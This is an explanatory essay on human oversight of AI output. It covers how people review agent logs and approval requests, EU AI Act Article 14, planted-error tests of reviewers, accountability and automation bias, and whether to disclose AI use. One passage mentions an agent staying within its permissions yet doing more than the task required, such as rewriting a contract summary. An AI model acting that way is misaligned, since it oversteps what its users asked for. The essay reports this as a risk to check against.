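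Most agents record their actions, but these records can be long and hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used an agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

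The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. The more informative finding is that several participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The steps that produced the wrong certificate date would also look reasonable.

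In the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. When they spotted an error, it took them about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistaken judgement with the new display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). These estimates are all rough because the study had only 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display's green check marks may have added to the false confidence, since the agent's own record determined which requirements got one.

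Some mistakes are too serious to leave for a final review, so many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of seven types of action, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. These are the developers' own estimates, and the sample is not representative.

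Developers who reviewed the finished code carefully did not seem to be more careful with the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but the result suggests that telling users about them is not enough, much like the mixed results for warnings.

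The number and wording of approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user could not tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what is in the file. People seldom report sessions that go well, so these counts cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

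It is reasonable to approve some actions without looking. If an agent makes 200 requests and each takes ten seconds to read, the analyst spends 33 minutes on them, mostly to let it open another public web page. He would do better to let the agent work on a copy of the client's folder and approve only the few actions he cannot undo, such as sending an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action. It also warns that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. An agent with permission to edit the folder could rewrite the contract summary when the analyst only wanted a cost comparison, so he also needs to check what changed.

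Experienced users may already be moving from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This can be a better use of attention than approving every step, as long as the user can stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

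### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. A tool for drafting supplier briefings would not normally count. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

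The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company with duties under Article 14 should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to it.

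Critics object that laws like this assume reviewers will be attentive. Vicente and Matute argue that current legislation relies heavily on human oversight without defining adequate supervision or the skills it requires. Human review is a weak safeguard when people follow a wrong label even while looking at the evidence against it.

The EU AI Act does not assume that human overseers will be perfectly attentive. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The article also puts much of the responsibility for effective oversight on the system's designers, and other articles require accuracy, risk management, and overseers with suitable training and authority. A detailed rule for reviewers might suit exam marking but be useless for medical devices.

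This answers the charge of naivety, but not the whole criticism. The warnings in the experiments were meant to produce roughly this awareness, yet in the third experiment people who had been warned still misclassified 32% of the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, so a company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still not know whether they notice errors.

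### Testing a review with planted errors

A firm can measure how well its review works by planting errors in briefings that it has already checked thoroughly. Someone other than the reviewers changes a few claims and lists the changes. The briefings then go through the normal review, with the usual deadline. Afterwards, the firm counts the planted errors that the reviewers caught and the correct claims that they wrongly flagged. It removes every planted error before a client can see it. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which briefings are part of one.

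Suppose the firm plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

The result also gives a rough idea of how many real errors get through. If the reviewers caught 28 real errors over the same period and their true catch rate is 70%, there were about 40 in total, and about 12 reached clients. If the true rate is anywhere between 46% and 88%, between about 4 and 33 errors reached clients. That is a wide range, but few firms know even this much about their own reviews.

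The estimate depends on which errors are planted. Beck and colleagues effectively ran such a test, and their participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors that involved the counting rules. A firm that planted only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should base the planted errors on mistakes it has found in real drafts, such as a lapsed certificate, a real source that does not support the claim or a conclusion that does not follow, and report the catch rate for each type. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. It planned to test this by comparing planted errors with natural ones, but there were no natural errors to check.

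Planting many errors in each briefing shows sooner how well reviewers catch them, but it also leads reviewers to expect errors and look harder. Planting one error in every few briefings takes longer but is closer to normal conditions.

Planted errors can also test a second reviewer. If the first manager missed 30 of them, a second manager who works independently and catches 70% of errors should find about 21. If he finds three, he is probably deferring to her or missing the same kinds of error. The firm can tell which by hiding her approval from him in the next test. If he then finds many more, he was deferring. If he still misses nearly all the lapsed certificates, he needs access to the register and someone to show him how to use it.

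## Deciding who answers for the output

Even a reviewer who catches 70% of errors misses the rest, and someone has to answer for them. The choice of that person matters before anything goes wrong, because it changes the consequences a mistake would have for whoever decides whether to check the output.

Suppose the analyst would pay $200 to avoid the awkward conversation that would follow an error in the supplier's price. At the earlier 2% error rate and 90% catch rate, the $10 check saves him only $3.60 on average, so he skips it and trusts the draft. If his name were on the price, and an error would cost him $1,000 in lost bonus and reputation, the check would save him $18 on average and he would make it.

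A signature can also lead to too much checking, so what people sign for matters as well as who signs. If the analyst signs for the whole briefing and any error costs him the same $1,000, he will spend $10 checking the date the supplier moved factory, although a mistake there would cost the client only $50.

### What workers do before they send a draft

In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) describe release work in detail. Between July and October 2023, they interviewed 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including lawyers, trainers, marketers and the head of an outdoor recreation company. Twenty-one of the 27 dealt with clients and 12 owned the business, so the person using the tool was often the one who would hear any complaints. Drafting was rarely the hard part. A financial consultant said work that used to take two hours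 now took 30 to 40 minutes. Much of the remaining effort went into making the draft safe to send.

At a Kenyan law firm, the standards for checking AI output came from legal practice. A partner told staff to treat AI only as a starting point and to go back to statutes and government reports. The firm's librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the law. The partner would not rely on ChatGPT for legal research until its makers promised to keep up with parliamentary reports. This condition is stricter than accuracy because it requires a commitment from the makers.

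Workers also had to replace missing sources. A sales and marketing lead found that the links ChatGPT gave "always goes to 404", the error code for a page that does not exist. The answers often seemed right, but the lead still had to search for "the reference points to defend" them. Such searches are useful but risky, because someone who sets out to defend a claim will tend to stop at the first page that agrees with it. Checking whether the claim is true means looking for the page most likely to contradict it. In the supplier briefing, someone defending the claim would stop at the old certificate on the supplier's website instead of going on to the certifier's register.

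Some workers would not hand certain judgements over to AI at all. The head of research at a printing firm used AI to analyse figures but would "never allow it to make financial decisions". A trainer in the power industry would not use it for unfamiliar subjects, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". By contrast, a partner in a supplies business had used AI to help write a proposal in a field he or she barely knew, and thought the result better than what many experienced people could have contributed. The trainer's position is stronger, because someone who cannot tell whether a proposal is good or just well phrased cannot vouch for it.

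Abdulhamid and colleagues recruited people who already used AI at least three times a week, and seven of the 27 came from the same law firm. The researchers did not test whether the checks caught errors. The tools have also changed a great deal since 2023, when one participant complained that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. Dead links are probably rarer now that systems search the web. But someone at the firm still has to be able to tell a client where a number came from.

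### When an output does not fit the place

Many drafts also needed repair because of what Abdulhamid and colleagues call *context misfit*, where the output does not match local institutions, language or the way local people and places look and sound. The law firm's partner found answers on Kenyan law "really Americanised". Once, the tool missed a case that changes how lawyers read a statute, apparently because the case existed online only as a scan. A colleague who asked for the creation story of the Meru, a Kenyan people, got one version, then a different one when challenged, then a third.

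The outdoor company's chief executive asked for a picture of a black man on a hike and got "a black face and white man's hair". A picture of a Kenyan landscape had snow in it. The company's voice software could pronounce "London" and "Everest" but had trouble pronouncing local names, and another founder's cloned voice had a British or American accent.

People fixed what they could by adding local examples, naming the exact destination instead of asking for a general itinerary, replacing generic claims with local sources, or trying another tool. Sometimes fixing the draft took more effort than it was worth. The outdoor company paid for one tool for a month, then dropped it after deciding it wasn't ready for the company's market.

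Only some people can notice these failures, which matters for deciding who should answer for the output. A developer in another country could see that the itinerary was fluent and the legal answer well organised, but it took a Kenyan lawyer to see that the deciding case was missing. The analyst's pump certificate may have the same problem if the tool describes the rules of the supplier's country and the client has to follow those of its own country.

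### Whether accountability improves checking

The claim that people check better when they have to answer for the result sounds obvious, and experiments with older kinds of automation partly support it. Skitka, in *Automation*, had students run a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that announced events. On six occasions the aid failed to announce one. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, although they knew that the gauges were always right. (They still did better overall with the aid than without it, because it was usually correct.)

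In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then found that making people accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced both kinds of error. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

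By contrast, making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, a pattern the group also reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). One explanation is that pilots already take responsibility for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, while students in a laboratory have no reason to care until given one. Another is that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments. The pilots' result cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers looked for the pattern afterwards and had not randomly assigned which pilots felt accountable.

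Generative AI may weaken people's sense of responsibility for their work. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026) had knowledge workers do a writing task with and without AI, then rate their confidence and sense of responsibility. They hypothesized that AI makes people feel more confident in the result but less responsible for it, and they report significant differences in their initial findings. This pre-study measured self-reported feelings, so it does not show that anyone checked the output less.

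How people work with AI seems to affect whether the result feels like their own. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work or rewritten it, even on tasks they could not have done alone. They lost it when they had only approved suggestions or did not understand the output. Having control over decisions may not be enough to prevent this loss. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), workers doing a 15-minute preparation task felt about as much control over decisions with AI as without it, but less ownership of the result in every version that used AI. People can answer for work that does not feel like theirs, as managers do, but a reviewer who only approves output is doing the kind of work that people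 are least likely to feel is their own.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether this affects checking, in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Everyone got the same documents, but some managers read that they had drafted them with an AI tool, others that "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, had drafted them, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

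Across all 813 managers, the label had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have an effect among managers whose own organisations list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In the initial survey, 23% of managers said their organisations do this.

| Managers with AI on the chart at work | Draft from an "AI tool" | Draft from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
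| Asked for a further review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

If 23% also holds for those who finished the experiment, this comparison rests on roughly 60 managers per label, so the exact sizes of the differences could easily be off. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern and found that none of them reproduced it. The experiment still does not show that the shift in responsibility caused the poorer reviews, because the label could have caused each separately.

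Business readers may get a stronger impression of the effect from BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article about the research. The summary reports an 18% drop in errors found, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but does not mention that the average effect was nil.

Asking for another review can be justified and isn't necessarily shirking. Managers in the experiment earned money for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, so those who had reviewed badly were right to want help. In an office, though, the second reader may assume that the first has done the work. When a further review was free, 98% of the managers in the comparison group asked for one.

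Wiles told HCAMag that people read an AI draft of their own email before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom". With a named agent, people can blame the agent for a mistake, even though it can't be penalized. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a company whose agent is called Kevin and whose staff ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Firms gain little from giving software a job title, so the evidence is strong enough to advise against it.

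So accountability probably helps when people would otherwise feel that an error was someone else's responsibility, and when they are able to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. But accountability cannot supply knowledge that people lack, just as the bonus could not in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

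### The user, the employer or the provider

The case for holding the user responsible is that the user is closest to the output. The analyst chose to use AI, knows what the client wants and can see that the certificate matters more than the factory move. He also has the last chance to catch an error while it is still easy to fix. Professions that rely on signatures already work this way. For example, a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, no matter who drafted it.

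Providers' contracts also make users responsible for the output. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. For individual users in much of the world, any use of outputs is at the user's "sole risk", according to a version of OpenAI's terms dated March 2026 and reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas.

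The employer decides how many briefings the manager reviews, when they are due and whether she has access to the certifier's register. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets get people into the habit of accepting outputs, so that a human remains formally responsible but has little chance to exercise judgement. Spatola is writing about government agencies, but the same argument applies to a consulting firm.

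Suppose that 12 of the 50 claims deserve a ten-minute check, that errors are equally likely in each of the 12, and that naming the manager as responsible raises the share of errors she catches in the claims she checks from 60% to 90%. In 20 minutes she can check two claims, so naming her raises the share of errors caught across the 12 from 10% to 15%. Giving her two hours instead raises it from 10% to 60%, and doing both raises it to 90%. Adding her signature to the form without extending the deadline is therefore the least useful of these changes, though it costs the employer the least.

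The employer also deals with the customer, and that relationship was central to the best-known decision on AI and responsibility, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, a passenger in British Columbia, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and was refused.

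Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot, as for any ordinary page, because the chatbot was part of its website. The site also had a page with the correct information, but the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

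The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today notes is not a court, though it still treats the case as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The chatbot may not have been generative AI, since Moffatt used it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. The airline also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The case does illustrate well why a customer would naturally turn to the company that deployed the chatbot, because Moffatt had no dealings with whoever wrote the software and no means of testing it.

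It makes most sense to hold providers responsible for errors that only they can prevent. If a model regularly reports an inspection date as an expiry date, the provider can fix the problem once, whereas thousands of analysts would each have to spend ten minutes catching it. The provider also sees failures across many customers. Carnat (2024), in *Human, all too human*, similarly argues that human oversight is not enough on its own and that accountability should extend across the whole chain from development to use. Carnat adds that technical fixes for hallucinations can increase overreliance, which is a reason not to make the provider solely responsible either.

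A provider can fairly argue that it does not know whether a customer is writing a poem or buying pumps, and that it could not price the risk if it had to pay for every wrong date. That justifies some limit on its liability but does not show that the limit should be total, and OpenAI does accept a different risk. Under its *Service terms* (2026), its obligations to customers who build on its models cover third parties' claims that an output infringes their intellectual property, with exceptions. OpenAI may treat the two risks differently because a provider has more control over what its model learned from than over what a customer does with an answer. Another possible reason is that large customers would hesitate to buy without that protection.

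The provider's disclaimer only partly settles who is responsible for the briefing, because the consulting firm agreed to the provider's terms but the client did not. The client has its own contract with the firm. If the pumps turn out to be unusable, the firm can hardly excuse itself by saying that a software company it chose had warned it to check the output.

### Blame without control

A manager who has the right to reject a briefing may still have little real control over it. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which comes from having the initiative and the information. When AI drafts the briefing and the manager sees it 20 minutes before the deadline, she keeps her formal authority but loses most of her real authority.

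David Woods, who studied how people work with expert computer systems, warned in the 1980s of a double-bind between responsibility and authority. When a machine simply presents a solution, the person using it can only accept or reject it. If she can't see how the machine reached the solution or work on the problem herself, she is responsible for a decision that the machine in effect made. Her review is a formality if she accepts every solution, and the machine is useless if she rejects them all.

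*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a person tends to take the blame after an accident, even for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known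 for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that they alone were blamed when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could see and do. A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and office work differs from running a reactor. Still, the pattern is easy to recognise in a firm that doubles its output of briefings, adds a box marked "reviewed by", and disciplines the named reviewer when a certificate turns out to have lapsed.

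Someone in particular must answer for the output, and it helps if people know who before the briefing goes out. If everyone involved can blame the system, the client has no one to complain to and no one at the firm has much reason to open the register. The software cannot answer for the output itself. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that responsibility cannot be given to an AI system, so the organisation around it has to build in the oversight.

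Most of the difficulty goes away if the firm treats compensating the client and assigning blame among its staff as separate questions. The client needs one party that will put things right without first investigating who caused the error. Within the firm, blame should depend on what each person could reasonably have done with the time and information they had, so the firm can compensate the client in full and still find that no employee was at fault.

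### What the analyst, manager and firm can vouch for

The analyst has checked 12 claims and the manager two, so nobody at the firm can guarantee a single line reading "I confirm that this briefing is accurate". Statements about what each of them did are more useful, because they can be true and someone can test them.

| Who | Should attest to | Should not have to attest to |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which claims he checked, against what source and when, and which he left unchecked | That all 50 claims are right |
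| Manager | Which checks she repeated, and that the recommendation follows from the facts as stated | Claims she had no time to look at |
| Firm | That both had enough time, access to sources and the authority to stop the briefing, and that it will answer to the client for all of it | That the tool makes no mistakes |

For the certificate, the analyst would write "in force, certifier's register, Tuesday". This takes a few seconds once he has checked the register, and he cannot honestly write it without checking. It also avoids the problem of the blanket signature, because he signs only for the claims worth checking and has no reason to spend ten minutes on the factory move.

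The manager's statement covers whether the supplier is a safe choice, which is the kind of judgement the workers in Kenya and Nigeria kept for themselves. If she does not know what a valid certificate covers, she should say so and pass that question to an engineer, whose name should go next to the answer.

The firm's part is the most likely to be left out, because firms usually write the form and employees sign it. A partner who can change deadlines should have to confirm that the manager had her two hours for review. If she had only 20 minutes, the partner can delay the briefing or send it with most of the claims unreviewed, but either decision is recorded under the partner's name.

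If the certificate turns out to have lapsed, the firm can use its records to trace the error. An analyst who wrote "register, Tuesday" without opening the register lied and is to blame. If he marked the date "unchecked, no time" and the partner sent the briefing anyway, the partner took the risk. If the analyst and manager both checked the register but it was out of date, neither did anything wrong, but the firm still has to call the client.

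## Telling recipients how the work was made

Before the firm sends the briefing to the client, it has to decide what to say about how the analyst produced it. It can say nothing, say that he used AI, or say which claims somebody checked, against what source and when. Saying nothing protects the firm's reputation, at least at first, and mentioning AI tends to hurt it. Describing the checks takes the most work and researchers have hardly tested it, but it helps the client most in deciding what to check.

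### What disclosure costs the sender

There is good evidence that people trust a sender less after learning that the sender used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the sender said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output.

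In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. The first group trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw only the loading symbol would trust the director more about 63% of the time. A second experiment with the same design gave similar results. A dismissal letter is a hard test for disclosure, though, because many people would expect a director to write it himself.

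Colleagues also think less of the person's work habits. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail. In one experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, so the penalty was not just for needing help. In another, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected to be judged this way and said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

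The penalty also appears when people can see the work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, showed reviewers identical computer code and found that they rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian had 961 US office workers judge the same email from a hypothetical colleague. Those who read that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that person for a prominent project. (Atlassian's headline figure, that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", is less informative, because a tenfold rise can start from almost nothing.)

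These results don't show that the lower trust is a mistake, although they are often presented as honesty backfiring. The experiments kept the work identical, while real AI-assisted work ranges from carefully checked to not checked at all. A client who learns only that AI drafted a page has some reason to be more careful with it.

### Where the penalty is smaller

The size of the penalty depends on how much AI did and on the kind of work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, had 547 people read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to help refine and present his or her thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. The table shows average trust in JT on a seven-point scale.

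| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the work email, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that even AI proofreading reduces trust. The results may differ because the description made clear that the thoughts were JT's own. Participants also considered disclosure important (5.4 out of 7) and did not expect it to make them view a text more negatively, so people may penalise it without noticing.

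People object most to AI when the effort is part of the message. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that they judge its use far more harshly for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that the penalty for disclosing AI use in creative writing persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. When Reif and colleagues described a digital task that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and people saw the AI users as slightly better suited to the job. A supplier briefing falls between the two because the client is paying for the firm's judgement but doesn't care who typed the delivery times.

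The penalty may also fade as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust partly because people see AI use as atypical, which makes them question the sender's commitment and authenticity. In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty nearly disappeared among people whose own teams celebrated AI use. Nobody assigned people to those teams, so this is only a correlation. The penalty still appeared in the 2026 experiments.

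### Saying nothing

Senders do fairly well by not disclosing that they used AI, because recipients seldom suspect it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 people emails in four imagined situations, some personal and some professional. They told some participants that the sender had written the email, some that AI had, some that it could be either, and others nothing about its origin.

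If recipients took the possibility of AI into account, their impression of the sender would be a weighted average:

impression = (chance a person wrote it × impression if a person did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI did)

People who read nothing about the email's origin judged the sender almost exactly as if he or she had written it. A reader who thought there was a 40% chance that AI wrote the email should have formed a lower impression, 40% of the way from that of a sender who wrote it to that of one who used AI. Inexperience doesn't explain the result, since 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. In an article for the University of Michigan, the researchers add that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious by default.

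In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine learning expertise to rate summaries of research papers. Some also had to guess how much AI had contributed. They could not tell reliably, but their guesses affected their ratings. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that disclosure settles suspicions about AI use and makes a text more trustworthy. That benefit probably matters most to readers who were already wondering whether AI was used.

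Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when a third party reveals that someone used AI. People often give this as a reason to disclose, but how strong a reason it is depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose the client's trust in the firm would fall by 20% after disclosure and by 30% after exposure (invented numbers). Judged only by its expected effect on trust, silence is better unless the chance of exposure is above two in three, and for one briefing that chance may be only 10%.

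If each briefing carries a separate 10% risk of exposure, though, the chance of at least one exposure over 20 briefings for the same client would be about 88%. Exposure is also most likely after a serious error. A client with a shipment of pumps it cannot legally use will ask where the 2028 date came from, and the firm will have to explain both the error and why it didn't tell the client how the briefing was made.

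The better argument for disclosure is that the client is the one who will lose money if a claim is wrong. Silence may benefit the firm because it keeps the client from taking precautions.

### What recipients can do with the information

Suppose the client has an hour to check the briefing, enough for six claims, and starts with those where a mistake would cost the most. The analyst has already checked the price, so checking it again saves the client only about $37 on average, compared with $360 for an equally important claim that nobody has checked. A client who does not know what the analyst checked may spend the hour repeating the analyst's work.

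The client may also know better than the analyst which errors would be expensive. The analyst might not have checked the delivery time, thinking it a detail, while the client knows that its factory will stop in March without new pumps. A label stating only that the firm used AI doesn't help the client decide which claims to check, because it applies equally to all 50.

A notice may still prompt some checking. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), people read short news articles, first without any notice and then with either a one-line or a detailed notice about AI use. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source. The results cover 34 people.

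| Notice | Trust in the article (out of 15) | Articles whose source readers checked | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.4 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 46% | 28% |

The one-line notice did not lower trust in the articles, and the detailed notice lowered it only for lifestyle news. Readers checked more with either notice, but everyone read the articles without notices first, so some of the increase may come from people getting used to the tokens. Readers cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking.

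Two-thirds of the readers nevertheless preferred the detailed notice, and many suggested a short notice with more detail for those who want it. Prajod and colleagues started with 40 people but excluded six who had missed or not read at least one notice, despite instructions to read it. The detailed notices described AI's role in general terms and included a promise of "transparency, accountability, and editorial oversight", but they did not specify which facts someone had checked. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how readers would react to a notice that did.

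### Warnings and instructions

Most AI tools carry their own notice. Kelley and colleagues tested possible wordings in the same 2025 survey that asked people about checking. Respondents read sample notices and highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful. The researchers work at Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a US nonprofit that runs public-service campaigns.

General statements that results might be inaccurate, such as "AI can make mistakes", did poorly, while instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!" and "Verify the results" did well. The general statements probably did poorly because most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes. Some respondents wanted more than an instruction. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check", and another asked which categories of answer were more reliable.

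The highlighting shows which phrases people like, but it doesn't show whether those phrases lead them to check the output. People also liked "constantly improving", and Kelley and colleagues recommend telling users about such improvements. This information may be true and welcome, but it doesn't help users find a wrong date and could make them check less. The instructions at least suggest a useful action, though they would be more useful if they named the source to check.

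### Passing the checking on

The researchers who popularised the term "workslop" for work that only looks finished wrote that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Gizmodo). It can also multiply the effort. If the analyst skips two hours of checks and sends the draft to five colleagues who each need to rely on it, they may spend ten hours between them. Their checks may also take longer than his would have, because they did not see which documents he gave the tool.

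The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). Coacci (2025) reports that 15% of workplace content was workslop, and contrasts "pilots", who use AI to improve their work, with "passengers", who let it do the work and send colleagues the result.

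According to BetterUp, respondents said each incident took them an average of one hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work properly. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The total is roughly $9 million only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $74 a month. If the $186 applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million.

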